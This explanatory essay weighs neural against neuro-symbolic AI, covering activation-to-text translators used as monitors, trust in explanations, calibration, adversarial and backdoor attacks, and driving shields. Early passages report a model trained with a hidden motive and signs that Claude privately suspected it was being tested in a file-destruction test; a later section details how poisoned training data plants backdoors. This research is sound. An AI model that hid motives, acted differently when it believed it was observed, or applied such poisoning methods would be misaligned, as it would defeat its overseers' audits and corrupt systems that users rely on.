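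Interpretability researchers try to get around the problem by examining what happens inside the network. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, the intermediate results of its computation. For years, researchers aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour.

Two leading teams have moved away from that ambition. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was turning to more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to Lindsey, describing a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating activations into text works well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already uses. The team does not consider these tools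 reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such translator. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short text about it.
2. The second copy receives only that text and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

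If a model's activation can be rebuilt from a text translation of it, the text presumably describes something real about the activation. Anthropic tested this on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor using the activation-to-text translator identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% using other interpretability tools alone.

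The translator also turned up thoughts that the model had not written down. In a test of whether Claude would destroy files while coding, the translations suggested in 16% of cases that the model suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. Such signs are useful leads, but the translator sometimes produces details that aren't in the text the model was reading. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods.

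As with the digit adder, these inventions arise because training rewards the reconstruction at the end, not the truth of the text in the middle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training explicitly encourages faithful explanations.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much this matters on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two copies normally start by learning from another model's guesses about what the network might be thinking. The researchers replaced these guesses with deliberately false ones. After training, 99.3% of the translator's statements were implausible given the text, but its reconstructions still captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal version. Only 7.6% of the normal version's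 statements were plausible, down from 21% before the reconstruction training.

A likely explanation is that each text quotes the last word the network read, which accounts for much of the reconstruction even if the rest is nonsense. Larger models give more accurate explanations. Anthropic's translator for Claude Opus 4.6 was right about the general theme 64% of the time and about details 24%. Yet it reconstructed activations slightly less well than the small one, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a true explanation.

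In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, the network's basic units, in models with up to trillions of parameters. One neuron in an older image network became famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to prove that networks pack unrelated things into a single neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape that the two have in common. With ordinary improvements to that network's design, he finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis.

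According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be partly right. Knowing what each neuron responds to would make a network decomposable in Lipton's sense, but it wouldn't explain how billions of parts combine to produce one answer.

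Neural networks are therefore becoming less opaque, but the tools used to interpret them need checking too. The same tools could help people examine the concept extractors of neuro-symbolic systems.

### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is misplaced. Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain and lithium for mood disorders for decades without knowing how they worked. They also adopted treatments based on plausible theories that careful trials later showed to be harmful. London concluded that patients are safer when developers show that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use than when they only explain it.

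Durán and Jongsma make the related argument in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that a person can be justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it produces correct results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can establish that the process is reliable: methods that verify and validate the program, tests of its robustness, its history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. They add that transparency can start a regress, because if one algorithm explains another, people need a reason to trust the one that explains. For example, researchers had to test the translators of activations before relying on their output.

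The asthma case is the natural reply to London's argument. The pneumonia model had an excellent record, but only for patients who received the usual care, and using it to decide who goes home would have changed that care. London can answer that nobody had tested the model for this use. A trial that randomly assigned hospitals to follow or ignore its advice could have revealed the danger. But some patients might have died in that trial, and a doctor with a readable model could have prevented those deaths.

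It is also difficult to gather enough evidence that failures are rare. If a system fails with probability r on each occasion, its chance of getting through n independent occasions without failing is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that r is below one in a million, engineers need about three million occasions without a failure, because e^−3 is about 0.05. A car that meets 50 pedestrians a day would take about 164 years to meet that many, while a fleet of a thousand such cars would take two months. Fleets can therefore build up the record that London wants if their software and surroundings stay much the same, but a hospital that sees ten cases of a disease each year cannot.

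Explanations can also serve a purpose unrelated to accuracy. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to understand the rules of the institutions that govern them so that they can look after their own interests. On this view, a government owes a benefit claimant an explanation even if its system is nearly always right, because it may be wrong in that claimant's case and the claimant has to know what to dispute. Durán and Jongsma allow for this concern, since they think an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its output but doesn't by itself justify acting on it.

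When people are deciding whether to adopt a system for a familiar, frequent task, its past results are usually better evidence than an understanding of how it works. Understanding becomes more valuable when the task is about to change, when failures are too rare to count, or when someone has to contest a single decision. Even then, it helps only if people use explanations well.

### What readers do with explanations

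MYCIN's developers Scott, Clancey and colleagues write in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and other users are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Acceptance is a form of trust, but it improves decisions only if people become better at telling good advice from bad.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and participants saw either its complete formula or only its predictions. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at anticipating the model's predictions, which shows that they understood it better, but they didn't follow those predictions significantly more closely.

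The researchers also included apartments with an unusual combination of features, for which the model's price was far off. People who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting these errors, probably because the extra information distracted them from what was odd about the apartment. In the asthma case, by contrast, doctors found an error because they could read the model. But those doctors were inspecting the model itself and had plenty of time, while the participants in this study were making one estimate after another.

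In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people and AI work as a team. About 1,600 online participants judged the tone of product reviews or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could in principle correct the other. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, teams did better than either partner alone. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve the teams' results further, because it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

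The two effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI is right in 84 of 100 cases, and explanations make people 2 percentage points more likely to accept its right answers and 10 points more likely to accept its wrong ones. The team gains about 1.7 correct answers and loses up to 1.6, so trust rises but decisions may not improve.

These experiments used simple formulas, highlighted words and written arguments. Van der Waa and colleagues tested rules specifically in *Evaluating XAI* (2021), using a system that advised people on insulin doses for diabetes. Some participants saw the rule behind the advice, some saw similar past cases and others saw no explanation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both the rules and the past cases seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation.

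There is little equivalent evidence for neuro-symbolic systems. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (2024), Michel–Delétie and Sarker review papers from 2021 and 2022 and note that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their systems themselves. They also cite studies in which explanations helped novices but not necessarily experts, and in which explanations made joint decisions faster but less accurate. In 2026, Scaraggi and colleagues described collaborative systems built on neuro-symbolic methods as still underexplored.

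In the most comprehensive evidence on human-AI teams, an analysis of 370 experimental results by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and when the AI was better than the person. This is a concern for designs that let a human override the rules, because a person who is less accurate than the system will often overrule it when it is right.

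Explanations can still help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 participants mazes to solve with an AI's help. When the mazes were hard to solve without help, explanations that were easy to verify made people less likely to accept wrong answers. People apparently read an explanation when it saves them work. Rule traces are therefore most likely to help when readers can check the concepts in them against the world. For example, a passenger can look up to see whether a light is red, but a welder may need an X-ray to check metal for porosity.

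Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared several designs with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply received a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most, so a developer choosing by user satisfaction would probably have picked one that led to worse decisions.

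## Neural and neuro-symbolic systems measured side by side

To find out whether rules improve a system, and not just its users' ratings, researchers have to build the system with and without the rules. Both versions must use the same perception network, training data and training method, and differ only in the final stage. In the digit adder, for example, both versions process the pictures with the same network. One version then applies the rule for addition to the resulting digit probabilities. The other passes the network's internal numbers to a few more layers of neurons, which have to learn addition from examples.

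Few published comparisons isolate the effect of symbolic rules. Delvecchio and colleagues compared seven neuro-symbolic systems with black-box competitors on tasks such as fact-checking and answering questions about 3D scenes, and the black boxes scored higher in five of the seven comparisons. The largest gap, 20 percentage points, was in fact-checking, where the neuro-symbolic system had learned from a small training set. In fake-news detection, the black box probably won because it had a more advanced vision model. One of the two neuro-symbolic wins is also doubtful, because the two scores come from different measures. A buyer can learn from these scores which system did better, but not whether the rules made the difference.

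### Calibration and attacks

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared matched neural and neuro-symbolic systems on six tasks in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. The neuro-symbolic systems used Scallop, which works much like DeepProbLog but saves time by considering only the k most probable ways of reaching each answer. They trained these systems with different values of k and measured other properties as well as accuracy.

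One of their measures is calibration. A well-calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. To test this, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and n is the total. Suppose a system makes 80 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 20 with 60% confidence, of which 40% are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, so the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.20.

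Another measure is how well the system withstands an attacker who knows all of it, including the rules, and alters each input very slightly to cause a wrong answer:

attack success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy under attack) / accuracy before

If an attack cuts accuracy from 80% to 20%, the rate is 0.75. Richards and colleagues used the same formula for ordinary damage to images, such as fog and blur.

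The table gives their results. A range covers the versions with different values of k.

| Task | Accuracy, plain network | Accuracy, with rules | Attack success, plain network | Attack success, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Sum of three digits | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Sum of five digits | 0.28 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.99 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Number of 3s and 4s among five digits | 0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.31 | 0.07–0.09 |
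| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.77 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.97 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Leaves | 0.86 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.60 | 0.68–0.79 |
| Spoken words | 0.86 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.66 | 0.81–0.87 |
| Joined dots (Pathfinder) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.97–0.99 |

### Where the rules helped and where they did not

The biggest difference is in the sum of five digits, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, because the plain network had to learn each of the 46 possible sums as a separate category. Some sums are very rare. Only one in 100,000 combinations adds up to 0, while about 6% add up to 22. With the rule, the network only had to learn ten digits, each of which it saw often. The plain design could handle addition when there were fewer categories, since it matched the neuro-symbolic version on two and three digits.

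The counting task is better evidence for the rules because both versions were almost equally accurate. Attacks still succeeded about four times as often against the plain network. Fog, blur and similar damage reduced its accuracy by 28%, compared with 13% to 15% for the versions with rules. A learned final stage apparently adds weaknesses of its own, even when it gives the right answers on clean images.

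For the photographs, Richards and colleagues replaced the direct choice among ten classes with eleven concepts and a table that links them to the classes. The table defines a deer as a mammal with hooves and antlers, and a horse as a mammal with hooves, so a photograph of a doe fits the definition of a horse. Cats and dogs differ in the table only in whether they have retractable claws, which few photographs show. The plain network could use any visible difference, and it was more accurate and better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.13 against 0.16 to 0.18 with the concepts and table. Attacks destroyed nearly all the accuracy of both versions.

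The concepts for leaves (edge, shape and texture) are at least visible, but the plain network was still slightly more accurate and harder to attack. The best neuro-symbolic version was more accurate only on damaged images, at 62% against 60%.

In the speech task, the systems had to recognise 13 short words. The four neuro-symbolic versions identified individual speech sounds and used rules to assemble them into words. Two were slightly more accurate than the plain network, but all four were easier to attack. The rules may have made the system fairer, but only at some values of k, a technical setting unrelated to fairness. The plain network's accuracy differed by 6.5 percentage points between speakers from groups that were well represented in the training data and those from groups that were not. This gap shrank to 2.6 points with k = 20 but grew to 11.2 with k = 3.

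Rules let the system learn from fewer examples, as advocates often say they do, where the rule supplied what the examples lacked. With 5% of the training data, the neuro-symbolic version got 92% of three-digit sums right and the plain network got 18%. With 25% of the data, the scores were 96% and 93%. On the photographs, the plain network did better even with 5% of the data, scoring 41% against the neuro-symbolic version's 30%.

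Calibration was mostly similar where accuracy was similar, but the neuro-symbolic versions usually had a larger maximum calibration error. When summing five digits, it was 0.64 to 0.72 despite their high accuracy. Richards and colleagues attribute this to Scallop's probabilities, which do not have to add up to 1. A user who relies on the reported confidence to decide when to call in a person could be badly misled in those cases.

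### The shortcut in Pathfinder

Each Pathfinder image shows two dots among curved lines, and the system must decide whether a line joins the dots. In the neuro-symbolic version, the network estimates whether each of 1,024 positions contains a dot and whether a line connects each of 1,984 pairs of neighbouring positions. The system then applies the rules to search for a path from one dot to the other.

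Both versions answered correctly about 73% of the time. Richards and colleagues drew the dots and connections the network reported on top of the images, and these bore almost no relation to the real ones. The network reported the same small circuit in the same place on every image and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer. It had evidently learned to solve the task internally and used the concepts only to pass its answer through the rules.

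Inspection helped here because the researchers could find the fault by looking at a few pictures, without concept labels. They could not have done this with the plain network, which had no named concepts to draw. But an engineer who compared only accuracy would have slightly preferred a neuro-symbolic version, which scored 73.4% against 72.6%, and would have chosen a system that lost nearly all its accuracy under attack.

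Richards and colleagues link the shortcut to this vulnerability. The link is plausible because an attacker can change the answer by flipping one dot. But the evidence for it comes from a single task, and the neuro-symbolic systems for leaves and speech were also easier to attack than plain networks, even though no shortcut was reported in those systems.

### Poisoned training data

In a backdoor attack, an attacker who supplies training data puts a hidden mark on some of the images and gives them false labels. The trained system behaves normally until it processes an image with the mark. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules prevent this by comparing DeepProbLog with a plain network that had the same perception network, training data (10% of it poisoned) and training method.

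In the arithmetic tasks, the system receives a picture of one digit together with a number from 0 to 9 that the attacker cannot change, and has to add or multiply the two. In a clothing task, it receives a picture of one item and the name of another, and the rules require the two to suit the same season and cover different parts of the body. The driving task uses computer-generated streets.

The attacker chooses a target, the answer that the mark should produce. The success rate is the share of images whose answer switches to the target when the mark appears. It counts only images that the system gets right without the mark and whose right answer is not the target. The table covers the three kinds of mark that worked on every task. A fourth kind did not work on either system in arithmetic.

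| Task and target | Plain network | DeepProbLog | Highest rate the rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 13 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.08–0.10 | about 0.10 |
| Multiplication, 0 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 1 |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0.60–0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplication, 24 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.07–0.10 | about 0.10 |
| Clothing, bag | 0.99–1.00 | 0.80–0.82 | about 0.81 |
| Clothing, ankle boot | 0.98–1.00 | 0.55–0.57 | about 0.57 |
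| Driving, "forward" | 0.51–0.98 | 0.59–0.97 | 1 |
| Driving, "forward and stop" | 0.42–1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is what Corallo and colleagues call the target's reachability. For the arithmetic and clothing tasks, they compute it as follows:

R(t) = max_z Σ_c π(c) × 1[K(z, c) = t]

- t is the attacker's target.
- z is the concept that the mark makes the network report, such as the digit 7.
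- c is the known number or item, and π(c) is how often it occurs in the test.
- The bracket equals 1 if the rules K turn z and c into t, and 0 otherwise.
- max_z means that the attacker picks the most useful concept.

When the task is multiplication and the target is 0, a mark that makes the network read every digit as 0 gives a product of 0 whatever the known number is. The reachability is therefore 1, and the rules give no protection. When the target is 13, the reachability is 0 whatever digit the attacker chooses, because 13 is prime and greater than 9, so no two digits multiply to 13.

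Addition lies in between. If the mark makes the network read a 7, the sum is 13 only when the known number is 6. Any other reading also gives 13 for at most one known number, so the attacker succeeds at most about one time in ten. This limit assumes that the mark always produces the same reading. Engineers can calculate the limit before training, and the measured rates came close to it.

DeepProbLog resists the attack on addition because its network never receives the known number. The network therefore cannot pick the digit that would bring the sum to 13, and the rule always adds the number it is given. The plain network's final stage can learn to ignore the known number whenever the mark appears. Adding a filter to the plain network that removed only impossible answers would help less. 13 is a possible sum when the known number is 4 or more, so the filter would let the attack through in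 six cases out of ten. For the target 13 in multiplication, such a filter would work as well as DeepProbLog.

The protection therefore depends on an input that the attacker cannot change. The driving task has no such input, because all 21 concepts come from the same image and the mark can change any of them. The rules only stopped the attacker from making the car go forward and stop at the same time, which is impossible anyway. An attacker who wants to cause a crash would choose "forward", and DeepProbLog did about as badly as the plain network against that attack.

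To test an attacker who does not care which wrong answer the system gives, Corallo and colleagues raised every poisoned label by one, so that 5 + 8 was labeled 14. DeepProbLog's network could satisfy these labels by reading each marked digit as the next one up, and the attack succeeded 83% to 93% of the time, compared with 56% to 98% for the plain network. DeepProbLog was harder to attack this way on multiplication, because the product of 3 and 5, for example, would have to become 16, and no digit times 5 is 16. The attack succeeded 1% to 52% of the time there, compared with 80% to 91% for the plain network. In the driving task, the two systems were again about equal.

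Even when the rules blocked an attack, the perception network still acquired the backdoor. Corallo and colleagues found that DeepProbLog's network had learned to recognise the mark when only 1% of the training data carried it. If engineers reused that network in a system with different rules, the backdoor would still be there, and a previously unreachable target might become reachable. Tests on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor, because accuracy on those images stayed high.

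### More objects than in training

Conditions can change without an attacker, as when a system trained on pictures with three objects has to deal with seven. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that processes images and text. They trained one version on the smallest images to answer questions directly, with the rule written out in English. In the other version, the original model was not trained further and only named what was in the image, and a program applied the rule exactly.

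The table gives the percentage of correct answers for images with three, five and seven digits or shapes.

| Task | Trained to answer directly | Names the objects, program applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 80 / 3 / 1 | 55 / 58 / 52 |
| Exclusive-or | 100 / 47 / 52 | 97 / 73 / 60 |
| Do objects of the same shape have the same colour? | 100 / 64 / 58 | 96 / 90 / 92 |

The directly trained model did better on images like those in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, falling to chance on exclusive-or. It had learned something that worked for three digits rather than the general rule.

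Training gave the direct version an advantage on small images, so the comparison is cleaner without it. When asked directly, the untrained model answered 27% of the additions correctly on the smallest images, and 7% and 2% on the larger ones. With the program, it answered about twice as many correctly on the smallest images and far more on the others. After training on labelled concepts, the version with the program was the most accurate of all, at 86%, 68% and 53%.

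The program did not make the concepts reliable. With seven shapes, the model's concept accuracy was only 62%, but 92% of its answers were right because many misread shapes do not change the yes-or-no answer. On the addition task, where a misread digit usually makes the sum wrong, concepts and answers were equally accurate.

Results from other tasks are similar. Marra and colleagues cite systems that generalized from short numbers to longer ones, and from Tower of Hanoi puzzles with a few disks to puzzles with more. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), the solver-aided system LINC lost less than 5% accuracy on counterfactual versions of its problems, while purely neural methods generally lost more than 10%. In all these tests, the correct rule stays the same while the inputs change. Marra and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on whether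 the encoded knowledge still holds in the new setting.

### Unfamiliar roads

The most realistic of these comparisons concerns driving. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) added a shield to a trained driving network, TransFuser v6, without changing the network. The shield replaces any forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. Its five rules cover collisions on the planned path, speed, red lights, pedestrians and steering that is too sharp for the speed.

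They tested the system in a simulator on 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one uses objects like those the network trained on, and the other changes the objects' appearance or arrangement.

| Measure | Network alone | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar routes completed successfully | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Unfamiliar routes completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |
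| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes on which the car drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The rules helped most in situations unlike those in the network's training data. In one scene, the network misclassified a painted wall as open road, and the car accelerated towards it. The shield stopped the car because the radar detected a solid object.

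However, the shield caused delays. It can only slow the car or limit its steering, so it cannot get around an obstacle unless the network has already planned a route. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, the shield stopped the car and left it there until time ran out. On a separate set of familiar scenarios, the success rate dropped from 99.0% to 94.8% with the shield.

The comparison is imperfect because the figures for the network alone come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the shielded version themselves. That difference could explain the one-point loss on familiar routes, but it is much less likely to explain the gain of more than ten points on unfamiliar ones.

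The same leaderboard gives some idea of how much depends on perception. A planner with hand-written rules that received the exact position of everything from the simulator completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes. A learned planner with similarly privileged information completed 58.0%. The two planners differ in many ways, and the benchmark's creators supplied the rule-based one, so it may suit their routes unusually well. Still, the rules seem to have worked very well with correct information, but a real car has no simulator to supply it.

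### What researchers seldom measure

Michel–Delétie and Sarker searched the leading conferences of 2021 and 2022 for neuro-symbolic papers motivated by trustworthiness and found 54. Of these, 52 were about interpretability, one about fairness and one about safety. The researchers excluded papers mainly about robustness, but they did look for work on fairness and privacy and were surprised to find so little.

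Interpretability gets less attention across the whole field. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Colelough and Regli, which found that only 28% of neuro-symbolic publications addressed explainability. This is compatible with Michel–Delétie and Sarker's review, which counted only papers already about trustworthiness.

Security came even later. Corallo and colleagues describe their study of September 2026 as the first systematic evaluation of backdoor attacks on neuro-symbolic systems.

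### Small networks and correct rules

The networks in the matched studies are small by current standards. Richards and colleagues used a three-layer network for digits, and their plain network classified 77% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, although networks of the same type can exceed 90% with better training. Some of the differences might shrink or reverse with stronger networks. When Chen and colleagues tried larger versions of their model, up to 32 billion parameters, direct answers improved on addition and on the shapes but stayed near chance on exclusive-or. The larger models also named the objects more accurately, which helped the version with the program too. Today's frontier models are far more capable and reason at length before they answer, so their scores on such tasks would probably be very different.

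Most of the rules were also about as accurate as rules can be. Addition has no exceptions, and the labels in the artificial driving task come from the same rules that DeepProbLog received. The concept table for the photographs was the only clearly imperfect set of rules that Richards and colleagues used, and the plain network did better on that task. None of the studies deliberately gave a system a wrong rule to measure the harm. Leaving out this test favours the neuro-symbolic systems, because a mistake in the rules would not affect a plain network trained on correct answers.

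Researchers outside a frontier laboratory could use Chen and colleagues' design to test its best model, because the design doesn't require replacing the model's final stage, which only the laboratory can do. They could ask the model to choose an action directly from a street image, then ask it only to name the concepts in the image and have a program apply the traffic rules. They would need street images with labelled concepts, some from unfamiliar places, and a set of rules with known gaps. They would also have to decide whether the model may write and run code when it answers directly, because a model that writes a correct program for the traffic rules has built much of a neuro-symbolic system itself.
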